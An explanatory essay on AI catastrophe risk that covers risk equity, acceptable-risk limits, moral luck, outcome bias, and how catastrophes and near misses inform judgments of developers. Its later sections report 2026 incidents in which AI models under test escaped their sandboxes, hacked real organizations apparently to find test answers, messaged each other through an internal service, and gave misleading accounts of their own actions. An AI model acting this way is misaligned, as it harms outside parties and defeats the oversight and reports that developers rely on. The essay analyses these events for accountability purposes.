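Two policies can have the same expected number of deaths and still differ in who bears the risk and how many people could die at once. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that *risk equity*, a preference for spreading the risk of death evenly, conflicts with *catastrophe aversion*, a preference for avoiding large numbers of deaths at once even when the expected number stays the same.

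Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. The risk is as unequal as it can be, but exactly one person dies. If each instead has an independent 50% chance of death, the risk is equal and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the equal arrangement has to accept that chance.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) points out that Keeney assumed independent risks. The table extends one of the paper's examples, in which the expected number of deaths is always 0.75.

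| Risk to each person | How the deaths are linked | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | Independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% each | Independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| 37.5% each | Never both | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 37.5% each | Always both or neither | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Keeney found that equalizing independent risks makes a double death more likely. When the deaths are linked, equal risks can mean that the two people never die together or that they always do. An AI system that would kill everyone or no one is like the bottom row. Its risk is perfectly equal, so risk equity gives no reason to object to it, and catastrophe aversion is the relevant preference for extinction. Equity matters more when a danger falls on one group, such as people with a rare gene.

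It is unclear how many people are averse to catastrophes in this sense. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified life with separate small risks to everyone, and found that most respondents showed catastrophe aversion. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed the wider research and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. If future generations count, the case against risking extinction doesn't depend on whether people are averse to catastrophes, because extinction is then far worse than the same number of separate deaths.

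### The Faust parameter

Some people simply name the highest risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%, largely because he was curious about things like quantum gravity, consciousness and why anything exists.

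Häggström gives a different reason on Aaronson's behalf, that AI might save humanity from other dangers. This is closer to what Aaronson wrote a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* There he put the chance of existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favored going ahead with extreme caution.

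The risk a person would accept can differ from the risk they think exists, though Aaronson gives the same figure for both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Anyone who believed those figures and shared Aaronson's limit would have to oppose going ahead, at least if the catastrophe they meant was existential. Häggström, who also puts the current risk in double digits, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

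### The release, the company or the industry

Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept once, in exchange for answers to all the great questions. Häggström uses a calculation about a few dozen releases to warn against accepting the same risk for each new model, since a risk that is acceptable for one release is presumably acceptable for the next. The chance of surviving *n* releases at 2% each is 0.98ⁿ, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35.

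The next table covers a hypothetical case in which seven companies make five releases each. The last column gives the risk each could take if they shared a 2% limit equally.

| What we judge | Total risk at 2% per release | Risk allowed under a shared 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| One release | 2% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| One company's five releases | 9.6% | About 1 in 350 |
| All 35 releases | 50.7% | 1 in 50 |

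These totals assume that each release brings a separate 2% risk. If all the danger came from one unknown fact about AI, which the first release would reveal, 35 releases would be no riskier than one. But developers keep making their models more capable, so a new model can be dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not. The total risk is probably between 2% and 51%, and even a fairly low figure in that range is far more than Aaronson offered to accept.

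The limit on extinction risk should therefore apply to the whole industry, because humanity can be lost only once, whichever company is responsible. A limit for each release is the easiest to apply but protects people least, since companies can make more releases. A limit for each company has the same weakness if new companies keep entering the industry.

An industry doesn't make decisions, though, so we still have to judge companies. We could do this using Zhao's second answer to the reluctant rescuer, which is to ask what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, and to let nobody be an exception without a reason. This test favors boldness in rescues, but in AI it counts against any company whose policy would push the total past the limit if all its competitors adopted it.

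By that standard, the careful developer passes even if its 1 in 10,000 is a risk of extinction, since the industry could make about 200 such releases before reaching 2%. The careless developer would reach 2% with just two releases. An equal share of that 2% is only a starting point, because competitors may take more than theirs. A company's next release could then become unacceptable even though its models were as safe as before.

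## Do lucky and unlucky risk-takers deserve the same blame?

A developer can use a limit on risk to decide whether to go ahead with its next release, but the limit doesn't determine how much blame the developer deserves once that release has gone well or badly. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using examples about drivers. Suppose two truck drivers both put off having their brakes checked. One gets home without ever needing to brake hard. A child runs in front of the other, the brakes respond too slowly, and the child dies. The drivers were equally careless, but it seems wrong to treat them alike.

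Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the problem famous in a pair of essays in 1976. We tend to blame the second driver more, even though neither driver controlled whether a child would run into the road. Nagel noticed that this conflicts with the *control principle*, the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when something beyond a person's control affects how much praise or blame that person deserves.

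The drivers differ in *resultant luck*, or luck in how their actions turn out. Nagel also described luck in character and luck in circumstances. To illustrate luck in circumstances, he describes a man who leads a quiet life in Argentina but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had not left Germany on business before the Nazis took power. The careless developer's lucky and unlucky releases differ only in resultant luck, since the policy and the odds are the same.

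### Gauguin's gamble

Williams first asked whether results could rationally justify a choice, and only then turned to morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that his main example is loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin feels some responsibility for his family and is reasonably happy with them, but he abandons them for a tropical island where he hopes to become a great painter. He can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, so nobody could tell at the time whether it was justified.

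Only some failures would count against Gauguin. He would have been wrong to go if he had painted for years and produced mediocre work, but if an injury on the voyage had kept him from ever painting again, he would not have found out whether he was right.

A developer might similarly say that its gamble will have been justified if its models go on to cure major diseases. If its investors withdrew and it closed, nobody would learn whether the gamble was justified. If it instead finished a model that killed a million people, the gamble would have failed by the developer's own standard.

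Success would help an AI developer's case more than it helps Gauguin's in Bernard Williams's example, where he leaves his family to paint. His family loses him however well he paints, and Williams accepted that they might still have a complaint if he succeeded. If a risky release goes well, the people it endangered can complain only about having been put at risk.

Nagel doubted that Gauguin's case involved moral luck. He argued that if success can't justify Gauguin to other people, it may still determine how Gauguin feels about his life, but those feelings need not be moral. It is also unclear why the justification has to wait until he succeeds or fails. Gauguin had some evidence of his talent when he left, such as his earlier paintings, and a prospectivist would judge him by that evidence.

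Williams thought the example showed that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck, or it is not the supreme kind of value. An ambitious developer could use the second option to argue that its achievements matter more than its moral failings, but its case would be weaker than an artist's. It is much easier to believe that great art can outweigh a duty to one's family than that a successful product can outweigh a reckless gamble with strangers' lives.

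### Does harm add to blame?

The simplest way to keep the control principle is to deny that the second driver deserves more blame. Enoch and Marmor do this in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, because they think we would need very strong reasons to give up the principle and that nobody has supplied them. They still have to explain why the second driver *seems* more blameworthy.

Zimmerman argues that we confuse how much someone is to blame with what they are to blame for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* illustrates this with two would-be murderers. The one who succeeds is responsible for a death and the one who fails isn't, but they may be equally blameworthy. On this view, the unlucky careless developer is to blame for a million deaths and the lucky one only for a reckless release, yet they deserve the same amount of blame. In the earlier example, about 100 of the careless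 developer's 10,000 releases end in catastrophe. If the public blamed the developer only for those, it would overlook the other 99% of releases, which deserve just as much blame.

Zimmerman follows the control principle further than most people would. In his view, someone who would have committed a murder but never had the opportunity is as blameworthy as the murderer, even though they are not to blame for anything. His view implies the same about a start-up that would release anything for money but whose models are too weak to hurt anyone. It makes sense not to trust that start-up with a stronger model, but it is harder to believe that it already deserves as much blame as the careless developer.

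Robert Hartman, a philosopher who defends moral luck, thinks that once we start excluding luck from judgments of blame, we have no principled place to stop. Nobody fully controls their own character or circumstances, so if we exclude every kind of luck, hardly anyone deserves blame for anything. But we already let luck in circumstances affect blame when we blame the camp officer more than the man in Argentina. Hartman sees no good reason to treat luck in results differently.

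One possible reason is that circumstances affect what people decide to do, whereas resultant luck affects only what happens after they decide. The careless developer made a reckless release, whether or not anyone died, and the start-up never did. The decision therefore seems a natural place to draw the line between the two kinds of luck, though Hartman can still answer that people control neither.

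Even if resultant luck can affect blame, a careful developer who is unlucky need not be blameworthy. Nagel thought that a driver who killed a child through no fault of his own would feel terrible but would have no reason to blame himself. On this view, bad luck can increase blame only when the person was already at fault.

Small faults are more of a problem for defenders of moral luck. Suppose an otherwise careful developer skips a routine test, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, skipping the test adds 10 expected deaths. The careless developer's policy adds 9,900. Now suppose the first developer's release ends in catastrophe and the careless developer's doesn't. If each death added a fixed amount of blame, the first developer would deserve far more, although its fault was about a thousand times smaller. A defender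 of moral luck could avoid this by saying that harm multiplies the blame a fault deserves. The careless developer would then deserve more blame even if a catastrophe multiplied blame by a hundred.

Two other explanations of our reaction to the drivers are consistent with the control principle. A death may be evidence of carelessness that we would otherwise have missed. That explanation doesn't apply to the developers in the example, because we already know both policies. Alternatively, the driver who killed a child may be no more to blame than the other driver but have further obligations, such as facing the parents, answering questions and trying to make amends.

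The next table shows how much blame each developer deserves on each of the four answers.

| Answer | Careful, no catastrophe | Careful, catastrophe | Careless, no catastrophe | Careless, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck never changes the amount of blame | None | None | Heavy | Equally heavy |
| Bad luck increases blame | None | None | Some | Much more |
| Outcomes are only evidence of fault | None | None, since we know the odds | Heavy | Equally heavy, since we know the odds |
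| Harm creates new duties | None | None, but duties to repair | Heavy | Equally heavy, plus duties to repair |

The four answers agree about the two cases where judging by policy conflicts with judging by outcome. Under all four, a careless developer that harms nobody deserves blame, and a careful one that causes a catastrophe does not. They differ on whether a careless developer deserves more blame when people die, and on what a blameless developer must do after causing a catastrophe.

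### What a careful developer owes after a catastrophe

Williams imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, even a passenger in his cab. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*, the regret of someone who caused a harm, whether or not they were at fault. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but Williams thought they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too quickly. The driver may also want to do something for the family, even if it can only be a gesture.

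Susan Wolf developed this idea into a compromise. She thinks outsiders should blame two equally careless drivers equally, but that the one who killed someone should feel worse and take on more responsibility. She believes good people accept a special connection with the results of their actions, even when they were not at fault. She compares this to generosity, because it means giving more than others can demand.

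A company can't feel regret, though the people who approved the release can, but it can act as a decent driver would. After a catastrophe, a careful developer should withdraw the model if it can, give investigators its records, warn other developers about what failed and help the survivors. Some of these duties fall on the developer because it knows the model best. Others seem fair because it chose to take the risk and stood to profit, while most of the victims did neither.

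"Generosity" may be too weak a word for duties like these. If the driver never visits the child's parents, we might think less of him without thinking he has wronged them. But a developer that refuses to tell investigators how its model killed a million people commits a new wrong, which it can't blame on bad luck.

Regret can also lead engineers to abandon a policy that was better than any alternative, if they treat the catastrophe as proof of their own guilt. They should change the policy if the catastrophe shows that the odds were worse than they thought, but its size alone doesn't show this.

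### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

All of this assumes we can tell a careful developer from a careless one after a disaster. Experiments suggest two reasons people find that difficult.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the odds are known. A juror shows hindsight bias if they hear about the careful developer's catastrophe and conclude, with no other evidence about the risk, that it must really have been 1 in 100. A juror shows outcome bias if they accept the figure of 1 in 10,000 but still think worse of the decision because people died.

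The 20 students in Baron and Hershey's experiment knew the odds, so hindsight bias can't explain their ratings. Across all the medical cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher on the scale from −3 to 3 when the outcome was good. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

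In a later experiment, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the result, so there was nothing more to learn about the odds. They rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Another man took the certain $200 and then found out what the gamble would have paid. People rated his decision 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. The same bias could lead people to judge a developer more harshly for withholding a dangerous model if a competitor releases a similar one and nothing goes wrong.

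Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the patient lived and 0.45 if he died. Psychologists often express such a gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient made it himself.

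Unlike the students, most of these participants said that they should take the outcome into account. Some may have thought the question included the possible outcomes that the physician had to weigh, which are relevant. But the 44 people who said that the outcome should not count also showed the bias, with a *d* of 0.64.

Hindsight bias plays a larger role when nobody states the odds. In an experiment from Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck*, 566 participants each read one of two versions of a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. He drowns in one version and is still standing where she left him in the other. Participants who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among the others. They were also more likely to say the mother should have known the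 risk was high, and they judged her more harshly.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may also use an outcome to infer what was in someone's mind. Kneer and Machery found no sign of this. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother knew and believed, but they disagreed about how dangerous the situation was and therefore about how negligent she had been. Nobes (2023) points out that most research on outcomes and moral judgment has varied intentions and results but left out negligence.

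Cushman found another way outcomes can distort blame. In his first experiments, the sculpture student's partner either burned his hand or let go of the metal in time. Cushman then changed the harmless ending so that the partner let go but burned himself on a different piece of metal. Participants blamed the student less in this version than when nobody got hurt, even if she had been trying to burn him. Whether she caused the harm explained 56% of the variation in blame in the new version, while whether harm occurred explained 22% in the original.

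Cushman's explanation is that people look for whoever caused a harm and go easier on anyone who turns out not to have caused it. If people judge carelessness the same way, one developer's catastrophe could make its equally careless competitors look better.

### Comparing both cases side by side

The philosophers' puzzle concerns people who compare both drivers, but most of these experiments showed each person only one ending. Kneer and Machery therefore gave 95 people both bath stories. Of these, 89% gave the two mothers the same rating for how wrong their behavior was, and 87% gave them the same rating for how blameworthy they were. Only 64% thought that both deserved the same punishment.

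Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found a similar pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. The river then either stays low or floods, killing a worker and his two children. The table gives Cohen's *d* for the difference between the good and bad endings.

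| Story | What each participant saw | Participants | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | One ending | 196 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Bath | Both endings | 95 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Flood | One ending | 169 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Flood | Both endings | 84 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Flood | One ending and an expert's estimate of the risk | 169 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant luck hardly arises, because few people still believe on reflection that the unlucky person is more to blame. Their finding weakens any argument for moral luck that relies on everyone finding it obvious, but Hartman's argument doesn't depend on how most people rate the two mothers. Participants who saw both stories could also guess what the researchers were testing and may have wanted to look consistent. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their earlier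 answers and repeated them.

The experiments also differ on whether people judge blame more as they judge punishment or as they judge wrongness. Cushman found that blame depended on outcomes about as much as punishment did, whereas Kneer and Machery found that it was closer to wrongness. The wording may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the person was, and people may think about who caused the harm when they read "blame".

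In both sets of studies, people favor harsher punishment for worse outcomes, even when they compare the cases directly. Kneer and Machery don't find this puzzling, because punishment can serve purposes other than giving people what they deserve, such as deterrence. Someone could therefore blame two careless developers equally and, without contradiction, support a heavier penalty for the one whose model caused deaths.

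Real judgments are more like the experiments in which participants read only one ending. After a catastrophe, the public sees the developer that caused it but not the developers that took the same risk without causing a catastrophe.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways to reduce the effect. Asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned the ending made no significant difference. The effect on blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48 when the researchers described both possible endings and then said which one had happened.

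In another version of the experiment, an expert witness stated that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. Participants then judged the risk and the farmer's negligence similarly whichever ending they read, though they still blamed the farmer somewhat more after the bad one. An AI developer on trial would need a comparable estimate, preferably one that an independent party had recorded before the release. Even that might not be enough, since more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5% after hearing the expert's estimate.

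## How much does an outcome reveal about the policy behind it?

Outsiders rarely have a risk estimate that the developer recorded before release. They usually see little of the developer's policy beyond its published framework, and have to infer the rest from what happens. So even if an outcome doesn't change how much blame a developer deserves, it can still be a clue to what kind of developer it is.

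### What a catastrophe shows

*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. We start with the odds that a developer is careless and multiply them by how many times as likely the evidence is under a careless policy as under a careful one. Suppose a developer is one of the two in the running example, but we have no idea which, so the odds are even. A catastrophe is 100 times as likely under the careless policy (1 in 100) as under the careful one (1 in 10,000). After a catastrophe, the odds that the developer is careless are therefore 100 to 1, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

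A safe release is much weaker evidence, because it is almost as likely under the careless policy (99%) as under the careful one (99.99%). One safe release lowers the probability of carelessness only from 50% to 49.75%, and after 100 that probability is still 27%. Canceling the effect of one catastrophe would take 463 safe releases.

The conclusion also depends on how common careless developers are to begin with.

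| Probability of carelessness beforehand | After one catastrophe | After one safe release | After 100 safe releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.75% | 27% |
| 10% | 92% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.99% | 0.37% |

To understand the bottom row, imagine 10,000 developers, 100 of them careless, who each make one release. On average, the careless developers cause one catastrophe in total, and the 9,900 careful ones also cause about one. If carelessness is that rare, we can't tell from a catastrophe alone which kind of developer caused it.

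The calculation also assumes that a careful developer's estimate is correct. Suppose instead that one in ten careful developers has misjudged the technology despite good procedures, and is actually running a 1 in 100 risk. Starting again from even odds, there is about a 90% chance after a catastrophe that the developer was careless, instead of 99%. If the developer was careful, there is a 92% chance that its estimate was wrong. A catastrophe is therefore often better evidence of how dangerous the technology is than of the company's character.

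An outcome is evidence about a developer's policy only to the extent that investigators don't already know the policy. If they know that the developer followed the careful policy, and that its risk really was 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe is no evidence that it was careless. Investigators are never that certain about a company, but the more of its test results and internal warnings they have read, the less they should learn from the outcome. After a real catastrophe, they would probably learn more from the documents they could demand than from the fact that it happened.

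### What a clean record shows

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been observed. If something has succeeded in all of *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A failure rate of *p* gives a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of *n* successes in a row, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is higher.

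For a developer with 20 safe releases, the rule puts the upper limit on risk at about 15% per release. It would take about 300 safe releases to show that the risk is below 1 in 100 and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, and no company will release that many frontier models.

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8. It was compatible with both the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

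Even these weak limits assume that every trial carries the same risk. Shuttle flights were at least roughly alike, but each new AI model is meant to do things that the last one couldn't. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the first 19 of a developer's 20 models were too weak to kill a million people, its record contains at most one relevant trial. Both the careful and the careless developer would have released the first 19 without such a catastrophe, so those releases don't help us tell them apart.

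The AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton and a coauthor make this point more generally, arguing that past success is a reason to trust a method only if we have some reason to think that whatever made it work before still applies. For example, a safety team may have an excellent record of catching models that give dangerous answers to questions. Whether that record is relevant to models that act on their own for days depends on how the team caught the earlier problems, which we can't learn from a count of successes.

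Clifton and a coauthor also question guarantees that we can find the best strategy by trying several and keeping whichever does best. These guarantees assume unlimited attempts and a chance to recover from any mistake. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have neither. They also can't observe directly which strategies prevent one, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as how models behave in tests.

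### Why survivors always see a clean record

Extinction raises a further problem, because no one would be left to observe it. Whatever the risk was, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far.

Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence of safety. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a careful AI industry and 1,000 with a careless one, where each release carries the same risk as before, but now of extinction. After 100 releases, about 990 of the careful worlds and 366 of the careless ones still have people. If you are equally likely to be in any of the surviving worlds, the probability that your industry is careless is 366/1,356, or 27%. That is the same answer as before, so survival counts as ordinary evidence of safety. But one can also argue that anyone who sees a record at all must see a clean one, so your survival is no evidence and the probability stays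 at 50%.

On either view, survivors can never see the strongest evidence of carelessness, which is a catastrophe that kills everyone. A regulator who waits for a failure before tightening the rules can learn only from smaller catastrophes, such as one that kills a million people.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, and people survive them, so they can supply some of the missing evidence.

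Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a developer loses control of a model and the model then does enormous harm before anyone stops it. The table divides the two developers' risks into these two steps.

| Chance per release | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses control of the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| A loss of control becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
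| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Near miss | 0.99% | 9% |

One near miss raises the probability that a developer is careless from 50% to 90%. Counting near misses also makes good results more informative. Twenty releases without a catastrophe lower the probability only from 50% to 45%, but 20 releases without even a near miss lower it to 13%, if we would have heard about any near miss.

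The nuclear industry uses this idea in *precursor analysis*. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed incidents at power plants and estimated how likely each was to have ended in damage to the reactor core. Analysts enter the equipment failures that occurred into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the other failures needed for an accident would also have happened. An incident counts as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, but the commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

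The same plant had an earlier near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they realized their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the core. The company that made both reactors knew about the first event but had not clearly warned the second plant's operators.

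People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or had a problem that would have ruined it but for luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

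In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses can make a given probability of disaster feel less dangerous. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people tend to take more risk if they think of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and less if they think of it as one that almost happened.

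### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, AI models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computer systems. The tests measured how well the models could hack, so the companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets.

The most serious case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models exploited a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, apparently to find answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and published a first account on July 21. By then Hugging Face had announced a break-in,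 without knowing who was behind it.

Most of the other cases began because test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, were mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started checking its own tests only after OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

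Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Hamit (2026) adds in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI had a second incident, in which its models attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target of an Irregular test. Google had three incidents in May, but Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the company confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had written about them.

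| Incident | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Its own monitoring, six days after the break-in ended | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | July 30 |
| Anthropic, a fourth from January | While collecting records for METR in August | September |
| Meta | From Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | From Irregular, in late July | September 18 |

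The models actually broke into these organizations' systems, so the incidents were at most near misses for something much worse, and nobody knows how near. A nuclear analyst has a model of the plant and some data on how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable model of the steps between an AI system breaking into a company and killing a million people. Anthropic notes that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given, which may mean that several more things would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The incidents are therefore much better evidence about how well companies contain and watch their models than about the chance of a catastrophe.

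### What the incidents show about each policy

OpenAI's earlier decisions reveal more about its policy than the break-in does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when models in training started leaving each other messages through the internal service. Later that month, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which models were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, four days before the break-in.

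Hindsight bias makes such warnings look clearer than they were, and a company that runs many tests must see many alerts that come to nothing. But the staff in June had already worked out roughly what the models were doing. Whatever its written rules required, OpenAI's policy in practice seems to have been to repair the damage and keep testing. The managers who handled the July outage also didn't understand the importance of messages another team had seen in May. That is evidence of a weakness in how the company passed on warnings, which would have been just as serious if the models had never got into Hugging Face.

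OpenAI's first account gave outsiders little sign of this. In July, it described the test environment as "highly isolated", although models had already reached the internet through the same internal service in May. The August reports corrected that impression, and OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". It has since restricted its test environments further and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. OpenAI is now treating the near miss as a disaster that almost happened, which is the better of the two reactions Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin describe, but it did not react this way to several earlier signs.

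Anthropic's main failure was not checking its tests for problems. Its January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran could have exposed the problem sooner. It later searched thoroughly. After finding the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

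Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because by the models' own accounts they had taken the targets to be simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it had relied too heavily on those accounts. It also said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Passing those checks was therefore weaker evidence of any model's safety than it had seemed.

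AI developers can rerun a near miss, which nuclear engineers can't do. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, and in July the company treated this as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the model from various points in the same episode, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now says that the good ending may have been luck. The same method can show whether a fix works. In a simulated version of another incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those models said they thought the situation was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

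Google found its incidents more reassuring. Its models stopped once they detected that they had entered real companies' systems, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. The fact that the models stopped is some evidence in Google's favor. But even if the three incidents were independent, a model that would continue 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of stopping three times in a row. The models also stopped only after they had broken in. Google's reasoning looks much like that of Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who gave the manager credit for a mission that luck had saved.

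We know least about Meta's policy. Meta hadn't detected its incident itself, and it promised a full account once it had the facts. The same problem with Irregular's tests affected all four companies, so their incidents there are not four independent signs of carelessness. Sabin cites an unnamed source who said Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which may have led each side to expect the tests to run differently. If that is right, the incidents point to a shared weakness in how the companies planned tests with their supplier.

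### Comparing companies that disclose different amounts

Ranking the companies by how many of these incidents they had can penalize a company for searching. Anthropic would come last with four, behind Google with three, OpenAI with two and Meta with one. Anthropic found its fourth because it was assembling records for outside investigators, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

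Disclosure can even reverse the meaning of the evidence. In the earlier example, a near miss was about nine times as likely under the careless policy. Suppose the careful developer finds and publishes 90% of its near misses and the careless one only 5%. A *published* near miss is then about twice as likely to come from the careful developer, so hearing of one should lower the probability of carelessness from 50% to 34%. Real disclosure rates are unknown, and a company's openness may also be evidence about its policy. Still, nobody can interpret a count of incidents without some idea of how hard each company looked for them and how much it disclosed.

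OpenAI's record shows how incomplete such counts can be. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's models took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In September the company published six further cases and a procedure for reporting more, but warned that the cases were not evidence of how often its models misbehave. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, it also pointed out that no industry-wide standard exists for what developers should disclose.

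Some organizations report even minor events. METR (2026) announced that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed its systems without reaching sensitive information. It classed both as near misses and spent more on security. Someone who only counted reports would think METR was less secure than a company that had reported nothing.

Outside investigators can correct some of this, but they may not be free to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from its work on the break-ins, lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

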